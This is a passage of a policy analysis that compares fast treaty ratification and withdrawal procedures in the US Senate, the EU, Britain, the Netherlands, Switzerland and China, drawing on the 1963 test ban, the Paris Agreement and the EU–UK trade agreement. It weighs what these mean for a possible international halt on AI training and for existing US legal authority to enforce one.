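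Keeping ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready for atmospheric tests, as promised, had cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by the time Congress ended the programme in 1993. The administration also said it would expand underground testing beyond its existing plans. Several witnesses worried that the treaty might speed up the arms race, though most of the technical witnesses thought it need not.

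The Joint Chiefs would have been much harder to satisfy if the treaty had banned all tests. They had regarded a complete ban as an invitation to cheat, and the administration could not have offered them an underground programme. Leaving out underground tests therefore made both domestic approval and agreement with the Soviet Union easier. Defence officials might ask for similar exceptions to an AI halt, such as continued military research or readiness to restart training. Readiness to restart would be especially risky, since a government that kept its chips and staff in place could break the halt within days.

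#### Public opinion and the vote

Most Americans supported Kennedy on the test ban. A week before the Moscow talks, a poll found that 73 per cent cautiously supported a pact (Harris, 1963, *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*). In August, Gallup found that 61 per cent wanted the Senate to approve the treaty and 18 per cent did not, according to figures collected by the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Many people, however, had paid little attention. In one survey, about 13 per cent opposed the treaty, but 47 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men had no opinion or had not heard of it (cited in Terchek, 1970, *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty*).

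On 29 July, a week before the signing, officials were already predicting that 80 to 83 senators would vote for the treaty, NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty* reported. Forty-seven days after receiving the treaty, the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

### What the treaty achieved

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which greatly reduced fallout and benefited public health. Eventually, 108 countries signed the treaty.

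France and China refused to join. Kennedy offered to explore ways of making French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but President Charles de Gaulle would not accept help that limited his freedom to use nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, France later carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. Stopping China from acquiring nuclear weapons had been one of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting a test ban, but China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, about a year after the treaty entered into force, and held 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980.

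The nuclear powers that joined kept developing weapons through underground tests. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. The treaty forbids underground explosions that send radioactive debris across a border, but some American and Soviet tests did so. The two governments had an informal understanding not to criticise each other publicly over possible breaches, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013).

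The signatories said in the preamble that they would keep working towards a ban on all tests. In 1991 a conference considered extending the treaty to underground tests, but any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States refused. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature 33 years after the Senate vote, is still not in force. Countries that agree to a narrow AI halt in the hope of widening it later might face a similar wait.

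### Whether the missile crisis caused the speed

A common view is that the missile crisis led to the treaty. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, stress that the negotiations came only months after the two countries had narrowly avoided nuclear war. The History.com article *Nuclear test ban treaty signed* calls the crisis a "major impetus" for the talks.

The other reading is that the crisis only allowed governments to conclude an agreement they had already prepared. Kennedy told the Senate that the treaty grew out of a proposal Eisenhower had made in 1959. The limited draft had been proposed 50 days before the missile crisis began. Kennedy wrote in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, a private letter apparently sent shortly before the crisis, that the two sides were "nearer to agreement" on testing than on other issues. The U.S. Department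 of State likewise attributes the speed of the ten-day talks in Moscow to the years of discussion before them.

The timing is evidence against the first reading. The Moscow talks opened 260 days after the crisis ended, and negotiations failed again in between. Khrushchev accepted inspections in principle in December 1962, perhaps because of the crisis. But talks in New York the next month broke down over how many to allow, and in March he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection. He continued to reject a limited ban until late spring.

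The second reading, that the agreement was ready in August 1962, also does not explain why Khrushchev refused it then and accepted it in July 1963. The missile crisis probably contributed, because it made both leaders more interested in reducing the danger of war. There were other reasons as well. The Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China, and Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese by making them refuse a popular treaty. Kennedy had also called for better relations in a speech on 10 June, which Khrushchev praised as the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. CIA analysts thought Khrushchev might want to cut military spending.

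The Cuban missile crisis helps explain why the two leaders wanted an agreement, but on balance it does less to explain why the negotiations were so quick. Ten days were enough because the negotiators had a draft from the previous summer and had given up on the one question they could not settle. Pressure from the crisis had not resolved that question in nearly nine months.

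## Two legal shortcuts: the Paris Agreement in 2016 and the EU–UK trade agreement in 2020

The test-ban negotiators saved time by leaving out the question they could not settle. Governments can also save time by binding themselves first and completing some of the usual steps afterwards. In 2016 the EU ratified the Paris Agreement on climate change before most of its member states had. It also applied its trade agreement with Britain from 1 January 2021, nearly four months before the European Parliament approved it. The British Parliament dealt with the same agreement in a single day. Both cases had a deadline, though neither followed a sudden disaster.

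### The Paris Agreement's double threshold

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015 and opened it for signature on 22 April 2016. Each country must report on its progress but chooses its own target for cutting emissions, so a government could join without accepting one set by other countries.

The Council of the EU's *The Paris Agreement* sets out two conditions for the agreement's entry into force. At least 55 of the 197 parties to the UN climate convention had to ratify it, and those parties had to account for at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Neither a few large emitters nor many small states could therefore bring it into force on their own. The agreement took effect thirty days after both conditions were met.

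The running totals below come from Parltrack's record of the EU's procedure, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC)*; *Could Europe come up short in the race*, by the Brussels think tank Bruegel; and the European Commission's *Paris Agreement to enter into force as EU agrees ratification* (2016).

| Date in 2016 | Days since opening for signature | Parties that had ratified | Share of emissions (%) |
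|---|---|---|---|
| 29 June | 68 | 19 | 0.18 |
| 26 September | 157 | 61 | 47.79 |
| 4 October | 165 | 62 | almost 52 |
| 5 October | 166 | at least 55 | at least 55 |

The first 19 countries to ratify together produced less than 0.2% of the world's emissions. The share rose sharply in early September, when the United States and China joined on the same day. India followed on 2 October. The agreement entered into force on 4 November, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's status page, *Paris Agreement*. That was 196 days after it opened for signature and 328 days after its adoption. Governments had been aiming for 2020, according to Inside Climate News' *EU Vote Sets Up Paris Agreement for an Early Start*.

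### How the EU ratified ahead of its members

The EU had helped to build the coalition behind the Paris Agreement, but by September 2016 it risked not being a party when the agreement took effect. Both the EU and its 28 member states were to become parties, and they normally waited to join until every country had finished its own procedure. By 26 September only Austria, France, Germany, Hungary and Slovakia had done so. Some governments were also using ratification to bargain over EU energy and climate policy. A group led by Poland wanted concessions on how the EU's emissions trading system would treat its coal.

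The next UN climate conference was due to open in Marrakesh on 7 November. If the agreement was in force by then, its parties would hold their first meeting there and begin deciding how to carry it out. Countries that had not ratified could observe but not vote. As Bruegel pointed out, the EU might have had to watch others make the first decisions under an agreement it had done much to create.

The way out was that the EU is a party to the climate convention in its own right, separately from its members. It could therefore join the Paris Agreement without waiting for them, provided that their environment ministers consented unanimously. The European Commission had already proposed ratification in June, so the paperwork existed. The last steps then took 19 days:

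- On 16 September, EU leaders meeting in Bratislava called a special session of environment ministers.
- On 30 September, the ministers agreed to go ahead at EU level.
- On 3 October, the European Parliament's environment committee recommended approval.
- On 4 October, the full Parliament approved by 610 votes to 38, with 31 abstentions, and the Council, which represents the member governments, formally adopted the decision.
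- On 5 October, the EU deposited its instrument of ratification.

Member states that had completed their national procedures could ratify alongside the EU, and the others were to follow as soon as possible, according to the Council of the EU's *Environment Council, 30 September 2016* (2016). Every national vote was still required, but the slowest no longer held up everyone else. In July the committee's draft had asked only for a deposit by the end of the year, so the shortcut probably saved about three months.

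Poland could have blocked the ministers' decision, much as Türkiye blocked Sweden's entry to NATO, but it had less leverage. NATO could not admit Sweden without Türkiye, whereas the Paris Agreement looked almost certain to enter into force with or without the EU. A government that held out would have deprived itself and its partners of their votes at Marrakesh. This suggests that an agreement to halt AI could hurry reluctant governments by letting the first parties write the detailed rules and by setting a threshold they can reach without any one latecomer. The incentive to join would be weaker for a country with a leading AI developer, since staying out would leave that developer free to train models.

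The EU also ratified before its members had agreed how to divide the emission levels, which, according to Parltrack, they would do "in due course". That did little harm, because EU leaders had endorsed the overall 2030 target two years earlier and there was plenty of time to divide it up. If the EU ratified an AI halt before deciding who would inspect the data centres, the gap would matter at once. The EU treaties also leave national security to the member states, so the EU might be unable to accept limits on military projects on their behalf.

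### The United States leaves twice

President Barack Obama accepted the Paris Agreement for the United States on 3 September 2016, 134 days after it opened for signature. He treated it as an executive agreement and did not ask the Senate to approve it. Approval would have required a two-thirds majority, which he was unlikely to get. His successor could then also withdraw without the Senate's approval.

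The Paris Agreement's own terms slowed the first withdrawal. Article 28, quoted in the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025), bars a party from giving notice of withdrawal in its first three years, and a withdrawal takes effect no sooner than a year after the notice.

| | First withdrawal | Second withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump announces it | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
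| United States gives formal notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Withdrawal takes effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| Days from announcement to effect | 1,252 | 372 |

Between the two US withdrawals, President Joe Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021, 107 days after it had left. By 2025 the three-year bar on withdrawal had expired, so the United States only had to give a year's notice to leave again. No other country has left twice, according to *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026). The agreement still has 194 parties.

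Approval without a Senate vote may be quick to give and quick to withdraw, but it is doubtful that a Senate vote would have kept the United States in the Paris Agreement. According to Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme that tracks US policy, Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would also leave the UN climate convention. The Senate had approved that treaty in 1992. The government gave notice on 27 February, and the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) gives 27 February 2027 as the date of departure. The United States stayed in the convention throughout Trump's first term, so Senate approval may have offered some protection, but it did not prevent his later decision to leave.

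The withdrawal clause had a more measurable effect, since it kept the United States in the agreement for almost three and a half years after Trump first announced that the country would leave. It could not make the government try to meet its emissions target, which Trump said he would abandon immediately. A similar clause in an AI halt would preserve a clearer obligation, because other governments could at least tell whether a training run was still prohibited. But some governments might refuse to ratify a halt that they could not leave for four years.

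### A trade agreement concluded on Christmas Eve

Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020 but kept following most EU rules during a transition period that ended on 31 December. If the two sides had no trade agreement by then, they would trade on basic World Trade Organization terms, with new tariffs on many goods. An Act of Parliament barred the British government from extending the transition. Negotiators concluded the Trade and Cooperation Agreement on 24 December, a week before the deadline.

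The agreement was 1,246 pages long, and Britain needed a new law to carry it out. The government published the bill shortly before 2 p.m. on 29 December. It had 80 pages, with another 76 of explanatory notes. Fox (2020) calculated in *Expediting of the European Union (Future Relationship) Bill through Parliament* that members of the House of Commons had little more than 18 hours to read it. The next day, the Commons had about five hours for all stages of the bill and approved it by 521 votes to 73. The House of Lords passed it that night.

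The British Parliament often passes bills quickly, but rarely this quickly. Fox counted 117 bills since 1979 that had passed all their main Commons stages in one day. Since late 2006, the only bill to pass both Houses on the same day had been a two-clause measure on Northern Ireland in March 2007. For a long bill, the recommended minimum intervals between stages would have added up to about ten weeks.

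Parliament did not separately approve the treaty. Section 36 of the Act removed the usual period for objecting to it, so the government could ratify at once.

The European Parliament had the same deadline but declined to complete its examination in a week. The EU therefore applied the agreement provisionally from 1 January. It first planned to do this until the end of February, but extended the period to the end of April because the Parliament and the translators needed more time. The Parliament gave its consent in late April by 660 votes to 5, and the agreement entered into force on 1 May, 122 days after signature. No national parliament in the EU had to ratify it, because the EU had decided it could conclude the agreement alone.

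The four months gave members of the European Parliament time to read the text and question officials, but they may not have been free to reject it. By April businesses had been trading under the agreement for months, and a refusal would have brought back the abrupt break that both sides had tried to avoid in December. A provisional AI halt might create the same difficulty, because a parliament that wanted to refuse it would have to vote to restart training, which could be harder than voting against a halt that had not begun.

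### What British committees and scholars said about the scrutiny

The committees responsible for examining the bill mostly reported that they could not. The Commons committee on relations with the EU regretted that it lacked the time to scrutinise the deal more fully, in a report quoted by Tax Research UK's *It is with regret that Parliament will pass law today* (2020). The Lords committee that checks what powers a bill gives ministers received the government's explanation on the day of the debate. The explanation listed 13 powers, according to the committee's report on the UK Parliament's website. The committee wrote that report for a debate on 8 January, after the Act had passed.

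Hansard's *European Union (Future Relationship) Bill Debate* (2020) records that the Lords Constitution Committee accepted that the rush had become necessary, but only because of the government's own actions as the deadline approached. It also records that the committee's members recalled that many people had wanted to leave the EU so that the British Parliament would decide the country's laws. The UK Parliament's *Lords urge post-legislative scrutiny of EU Future Relationship Bill* (2020) reports that the committee asked for a review of the Act after its passage, which the government thought unsuitable.

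Parliament could have prevented this. In January 2020 the opposition proposed requiring the government to get the Commons' approval for any future agreement and to wait at least 14 days before ratifying it. Members rejected the proposal by 347 votes to 251, after the minister responsible argued that it would make it very hard to finish the talks by the end of the year. *Parliament’s role in scrutinising the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement is a farce* (2020), a commentary from the Hansard Society, a parliamentary research group, blames members for leaving themselves exposed. It contrasts the single day in 2020 with the five days, over three months, that the Commons spent on the bill for the treaty that created the EU's single market.

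Jeff King, a law professor who advised the Constitution Committee, was less troubled by the quick ratification than by the Act that implemented the agreement. In *Looking back at the EU Future Relationship Act*, King (2021) thought the government was entitled to keep its deadline, and doubted that more debate would have changed the finished treaty much. Parliament could have changed the bill, though, and the bill gave away a great deal of Parliament's control over how the agreement would change British law. Section 29 treats British law as already amended wherever the agreement requires it, without listing the amendments, so courts would have to work out what Parliament had altered. Section 31 lets ministers carry out the agreement through regulations that can do anything an Act can do, including amending the Act itself.

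King did not accept that the lack of time justified these powers. The government could have asked for a temporary law that expired after a few months, then introduced a fuller bill with weeks for scrutiny. Trade would have continued without a break.

His proposal seems sound, and it would suit an AI halt better than the law that Parliament passed. A parliament might agree more readily to immediate powers to inspect data centres and stop training runs if those powers expired. But if they expired before the replacement law was ready, the country would still be bound by the halt without the legal means to enforce it on its own developers.

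### Standing rules for urgent treaties

The one-day Act was improvised, but some countries have permanent rules for urgent treaties. These rules differ mainly in whether parliament gets a vote afterwards.

| Country and procedure | What the government can do before parliament votes | When the power or the commitment lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, exceptional ratification | Ratify for good | The power is unavailable once either House has voted against the treaty; no later approval is needed |
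| Netherlands, urgent conclusion | Make the treaty binding at once | If parliament refuses approval, the government must end the treaty as soon as legally possible |
| Netherlands, provisional application | Apply the treaty temporarily | When the treaty enters into force, or when the government gives notice that it will not join |
| Switzerland, provisional application | Apply the treaty temporarily | After six months, unless the government has sent parliament a draft approval |

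#### Britain

Under the normal British procedure, the government can ratify a treaty once 21 sitting days have passed without an objection from either House, and no vote in favour is needed. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, the count starts on the first sitting day after the government lays the treaty before Parliament. Because only sitting days count, the wait can be much longer than three weeks. To ratify the trade agreement by the end of December 2020, the government would have had to lay it by mid-November.

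The Commons can delay a treaty indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it, but it has never voted against one. The Lords have objected to one treaty, the asylum agreement with Rwanda in January 2024, and a minister can override their objections. Witnesses cited in *Treaty scrutiny* (Goldsmith, 2025) said that Parliament pays too little attention to treaties because these powers are so weak. Lord Goldsmith chaired the Lords committee that examines treaties. In PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, he and the chair of the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee noted that 148 countries require parliamentary approval for at least some treaties.

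Goldsmith's International Agreements Committee thinks 21 days is too short to scrutinise an important treaty. For free trade agreements, the government gives the committee three to four months by sending the text before the formal period starts. The government refused extra time for the agreement to hand the Chagos Islands to Mauritius, although it saw no urgency in ratifying. The committee then asked ministers to grant one extension on request unless they had compelling operational reasons not to, but the government would not commit to this, Goldsmith told the Lords (Hansard, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, 2026).

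Section 22, which Liz Truss used for Finland and Sweden, removes even the 21 days. The minister has to explain the decision to Parliament but can do so after ratifying, according to the official notes to the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*. When the government used it again in August 2025, for a treaty with France on small boats crossing the Channel, Parliament was in recess. The two governments had reached the deal on 10 July, but the committee learned of the plan only from a letter dated 6 August. In a reply published by the UK Parliament (2025), Goldsmith asked whether ministers had considered provisional application, which would have let the scheme start immediately and still given Parliament its 21 days.

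Britain could therefore ratify an AI halt within a day or two of signing it. It would probably also need an Act of Parliament to bind British developers. Judging by December 2020, a government with a secure majority could get one almost as quickly.

#### The Netherlands

The Dutch constitution normally requires parliament to approve a treaty first, but this approval can be tacit. Under an Act of 1994, translated in BIICL and CIL's *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice of the Netherlands* (2012), a treaty is approved if nobody asks for a vote within thirty days. Either chamber can ask for one, as can a fifth of its members, which is 15 people in the 75-seat Senate. The government explained in the Council of Europe's *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026) that it does not use this route if it expects a debate or if the treaty needs a new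 law.

In exceptional and compelling circumstances, Section 10 of the Act lets the government make a treaty binding before sending it to parliament, unless the treaty conflicts with the constitution. The government must conclude the treaty on the condition that it will end if parliament refuses approval, and must then seek that approval as soon as possible.

Dutch law limits provisional application. The government cannot apply a provision this way if it conflicts with that law, and it must tell parliament about any provisional application without delay. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, has said that almost two months was too long to wait, according to the United Nations' *The Netherlands (Kingdom of)*, a 2016 Dutch government statement. Provisions that directly bind private persons can take effect only after publication, though the foreign minister can shorten the wait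 to a single day.

After changing its social security policy in 2011, the Dutch government also used its right to end the provisional application of agreements with Botswana, Brazil and Mali. Neither Brazil nor the Netherlands had ratified their agreement, so notice was enough to end its provisional application.

The Act exempts some treaties from approval altogether, including those that last no more than a year and cost the state little. A one-year AI halt might qualify. The government could later propose an extension, but a fifth of either chamber could demand a vote on it. But even an exempt treaty cannot enter into force on signature if it needs a new Dutch law, and a halt that required inspections and penalties would probably need one.

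#### Switzerland

Switzerland particularly needs a fast route because its ordinary one can be very slow. The Federal Assembly, the Swiss parliament, has to approve most important treaties. For some of them, 50,000 voters or eight cantons then have 100 days to demand a referendum, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's *Practice Guide to International Treaties*. Joining an organisation for collective security always requires a referendum.

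Switzerland's seven-member government, the Federal Council, can apply a treaty provisionally if important Swiss interests are at stake and the matter is particularly urgent. This rule, Article 7b of the *Government and Administration Organisation Act of 21 March 1997 (GAOA)* (droit-bilingue.ch, 1997), has been in force since April 2005. Provisional application is blocked only if the responsible committees of both parliamentary chambers object. This gives parliament a say before the treaty applies, without the delay of a full debate.

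The six-month limit is the government's deadline for sending parliament a draft decree of approval. Provisional application ends if the government fails to send the draft in time, but otherwise it can continue beyond six months while parliament considers the draft.

The Swiss government can also leave a treaty urgently, on nearly the same conditions, under a companion rule in droit-bilingue.ch's *Government and Administration Organisation Act of 21 March 1997 (GAOA)* (1997). Other parties to an AI halt would have to account for this, because a government that can legally join within days may also be able to leave as quickly unless the treaty requires a long notice period.

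## How the United States and China can approve an agreement quickly

Several European countries could join an AI halt within days, but a halt would achieve little without the United States and China. Both can approve an agreement within weeks if their leaders want it. In the United States, the harder step would probably be passing a law to make companies stop training, because no existing law clearly gives the government that power.

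### Three American routes

The US Constitution describes one way to make an international agreement, in which the president negotiates a treaty and two-thirds of the senators present approve it. But treaties have made up less than 7 per cent of US international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *International Agreements (Part I)*. The rest are executive agreements, which are just as binding under international law. Brookings' *Types of International Agreements* (2020) explains that some of these rest on an earlier treaty or on authorisation from Congress, and others on the president's own constitutional powers.

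| Route | Who must approve | Where it can stall | A fast example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Senate Foreign Relations Committee; prolonged debate | UN Charter, 1945: Senate vote 32 days after signature |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Ordinary majorities in both houses | Committees in both houses; prolonged Senate debate | Interim Agreement on nuclear missiles, 1972: approved after 127 days |
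| President's own agreement | The president | Nowhere in Congress, though courts may review it later | Algiers Accords with Iran, 1981: in force the same day |

### A treaty in the Senate

The president sends the signed treaty to the Senate, which refers it to the Foreign Relations Committee. The committee can recommend for or against approval, take no position, or not act at all, and it has no deadline. Unlike a bill, an unapproved treaty does not expire when a two-year Congress ends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). It stays with the committee, whose chair controls the agenda and can therefore delay the treaty for years.

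Once the committee sends the treaty back to the full Senate, the treaty must wait one day on the calendar. Senators can then amend the text by a simple majority, although the other countries would have to accept any change. After another day, senators debate a resolution of ratification, to which they can add conditions, also by a simple majority. Only the final vote needs a two-thirds majority, so 34 senators can defeat the treaty if all 100 vote.

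The Senate often skips the waiting days, and even the debate on the text, by unanimous consent. A single senator can refuse consent and keep the debate going until 60 senators vote to limit it. The Senate can then take up to 30 more hours before the final vote. In an emergency, one senator could probably delay a treaty by a week or two, and a committee chair who opposed it could delay it much longer.

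With no deadline, how long a treaty takes to ratify depends mostly on how much the president and the Senate want it. The United States took 44 days to ratify the NATO protocols for Finland and Sweden, and 724 days to ratify the 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents.

### The UN Charter in 1945

The United Nations Charter was one of the most far-reaching treaties the Senate had ever considered, and one of the fastest it approved.

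| Event | Date in 1945 | Days since signature |
|---|---|---|
| Signature in San Francisco | 26 June | 0 |
| President Truman takes the Charter to the Senate | 2 July | 6 |
| Senate debate opens | 23 July | 27 |
| Senate approves, 89 to 2 | 28 July | 32 |
| United States deposits its ratification | 8 August | 43 |
| Charter enters into force | 24 October | 120 |
| Senate approves the terms of US participation, 65 to 7 | 4 December | 161 |
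| Truman signs the participation law | 20 December | 177 |

Harry Truman, a former senator, delivered the Charter in person (speech, Truman Library, 1945). By the time the debate opened, a correspondent quoted in the Evening Post's *WORLD CHARTER* (1945) expected almost unanimous approval within the week. Voteview's *79th Congress > Senate > Vote 65* records the roll call.

The war explains much of this speed, but the administration had also prepared the Senate. Senators from both parties had endorsed the idea of an international organisation in 1943. Tom Connally, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican, had helped negotiate the Charter as delegates at San Francisco, so the senators most able to obstruct it were committed to it before it reached the Senate. A president who wanted quick approval of an AI halt could include the committee's chair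 and its senior opposition member in the delegation.

The administration also postponed the most divisive question, how the United States would commit troops to the Security Council. Some senators wanted each commitment to be a treaty requiring approval by two-thirds of the Senate. According to the Nelson Evening Mail's *CHARTER RATIFIED* (1945), Truman cabled from the Potsdam conference in Germany that he would instead ask both houses for a joint resolution. The Congressional Record (1945) shows that a statement from him on the subject reached the Senate on the day of the vote. The Security Council never concluded any of the planned troop agreements.

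The Charter also needed a domestic law to cover matters such as how the United States would carry out Security Council sanctions. *This Day In History* describes fierce arguments in the Senate before the December vote. Counting from signature, the law took more than five times as long as the vote on the Charter. The delay did little harm because the UN was still being organised, but an AI halt would need its domestic law at once.

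### The Genocide Convention's forty years

The United States signed the Genocide Convention on 11 December 1948, and Truman sent it to the Senate the following June. The Senate approved it on 19 February 1986, by 83 votes to 11. The American Bar Association had opposed it in the early years, and some senators feared that foreigners would use it to challenge racial segregation in the South. Senator William Proxmire gave more than 3,000 speeches in favour of ratification, roughly one for every day the Senate sat from 1967 onwards.

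Congress then took until November 1988 to make genocide a crime under US law. The United States deposited its ratification on 25 November 1988, 14,594 days after signing the convention and 1,010 days after the Senate vote. Few senators would have defended genocide, but the convention was not urgent, and delaying ratification seemed to do no harm. Senators might also put off approving a halt if there were no visible AI emergency.

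### Approval by ordinary majorities

The president can also ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement through an ordinary law or joint resolution. This route avoids the two-thirds vote in the Senate but also requires approval by the House of Representatives, where committees and party leaders decide what reaches the floor. Senators can still prolong the debate, so in practice a disputed agreement needs 60 Senate votes instead of 67.

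On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on nuclear weapons in Moscow. The Senate approved one, a treaty on missile defence, after 69 days. The other, the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, needed ordinary majorities in both houses and took 127 days. Part of the delay came from Senator Henry Jackson, who sought and won a provision demanding equal limits in any later treaty. The agreement with the lower voting threshold took longer, but one pair of agreements is not enough to show that this is usual.

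Congress can shorten this route by setting special rules in advance. Under the "fast track" rules it has used for trade agreements, members cannot amend the bill, and the whole process can take at most 90 days when Congress is in session. Most trade bills have taken less time. Congress could adopt similar rules for an AI halt, perhaps with a much shorter limit.

An agreement approved by Congress is probably the most practical route for a halt, because one bill could both accept the international obligation and give the government power to enforce it. A treaty that restricted private companies would need a two-thirds Senate vote and, almost certainly, a separate law passed by both houses.

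### The president's own authority

An agreement made on the US president's own authority needs no vote in Congress. The president or an authorised official can sign it and bind the country the same day. The government has to report the agreement to Congress, but only afterwards.

In January 1981 the United States used this route to free 52 Americans held hostage in Iran. Under the Algiers Accords, it released frozen Iranian assets and moved American companies' claims against Iran from US courts to an international tribunal. The accords took effect on 19 January, and the hostages left Iran the next day. The Supreme Court upheld the main measures that July, relying partly on a law giving the president economic powers in emergencies and partly on Congress's long acceptance of such settlements. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow.

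President Obama could join the Paris Agreement without a vote in Congress because existing laws already let the government regulate emissions and the agreement let each country choose its own target. An AI halt would impose a specific ban on companies, which a president could not do by signature alone. If the halt also covered military projects, it could fall under a 1961 law that allows the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way only through a treaty or with authorisation from Congress. Whether a large AI model counts as an armament is debatable, but opponents would surely raise the question.

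### How easily a later president could leave

Presidents have withdrawn from international agreements without asking the Senate, even when the Senate had approved them, and the courts have not stopped them. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, but in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether he had the power to do so. George W. Bush left the 1972 missile defence treaty in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice.

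A president can usually withdraw from an agreement approved by Congress too. But the law implementing it stays in force until Congress repeals it, so American developers could still be subject to a training ban after the United States had left the halt. An agreement made by the president alone might have no implementing law.

Congress can try to stop a president from withdrawing from an agreement. In December 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new Act of Congress. No court has tested this law. Congress could put a similar clause in the bill approving an AI halt, and this would reassure other governments somewhat.

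### China's procedure

Article 89 of China's constitution lets the State Council, the central government, conclude treaties, as the Organization for the Study of Treaty Law notes. Under the constitution, the Standing Committee of the national legislature, the National People's Congress, decides whether to ratify the important ones. The full Congress has nearly 3,000 members and normally meets once a year. The Standing Committee has about 170 members and acts for the Congress the rest of the time.

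China's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990) sets out the same division. In practice the foreign ministry, usually with the ministry responsible for the subject, sends a signed treaty to the State Council, which reviews it and submits it to the Standing Committee. If the committee approves, China's president ratifies the treaty and the foreign ministry deposits the instrument. Treaties on borders, alliances and extradition must follow this path, as must those that conflict with Chinese law. Lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval.

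An AI halt would presumably need the Standing Committee's approval. The China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties* (2022) gives more detailed rules, which took effect on 1 January 2023 and list ten types of treaty that need this approval. The rules also require officials to report any treaty involving vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding it. The party leadership would therefore make the real decision, probably before China signed.

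China's NPC Standing Committee generally meets every two months, but its *Rules of Procedure of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2022) allow extra meetings when necessary and emergency meetings at short notice. On 24 July 2023, state media announced a meeting for the next day, at which the committee removed the foreign minister, Qin Gang. The committee usually considers ordinary bills at several meetings, but it commonly approves a treaty at the first. China could therefore sign an AI halt agreement, approve it and deposit its ratification within a week.

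In practice, China has taken longer. The Standing Committee approved the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, at the end of a regular meeting and 134 days after China signed it. The Chinese and American governments had coordinated their joining date, and the committee easily met it.

China signed the World Health Organization's tobacco convention on 10 November 2003, but the committee didn't approve it until 28 August 2005, 657 days later. The decision, reproduced in Tobacco Control Laws' *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2005), also banned cigarette vending machines nationwide. The Chinese state owns the country's dominant cigarette maker and collects large revenues from it, which may explain some of the delay. The government has a comparable interest in its AI industry.

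The United States and China have fast procedures for approving agreements, but neither has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which both signed on 24 September 1996. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. China's government submitted it to the legislature, which has never voted on it.

Withdrawing from an agreement is formally harder in China than in the United States. Article 19 of China's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties*, as reproduced by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, requires the same kind of procedure for withdrawing as for joining. The Standing Committee would therefore have to approve withdrawal from a halt it had ratified. But the leadership can summon the committee overnight, so this step would probably not delay a withdrawal for long.

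### What US law allows now

Many treaties have no direct effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains. Ratifying an AI halt might therefore not be enough to let the government stop a company that refused to comply.

Several existing laws could help. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys them and considers the Defense Production Act and export controls among the most promising. It concludes that a robust system for licensing frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation. A complete halt would need at least as much authority as licensing.

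On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation.

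Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, describes the order as unprecedented in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Rozenshtein found its legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. The order's main limitation as a tool for a halt is that it restricted access to finished models and left Anthropic free to train new ones. A wider order might keep foreign researchers away from a training run, but it would not stop American citizens from continuing it on American computers.

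The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. An extension kept it in force through September 2026. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the act fits AI awkwardly because its strongest powers were designed for steel mills and tank factories. The Biden administration used it to make AI developers report on their training. It is easier to see how a president could use the act to make a company produce something than to make it stop.

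The government also has informal influence. The Trump administration reviews new models under an unpublished framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president said the administration preferred cooperation to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). If only a few companies were conducting the largest training runs, a request from the president might stop those runs for a while. But a company could change its mind, and other governments would have little reason to rely on such a request.

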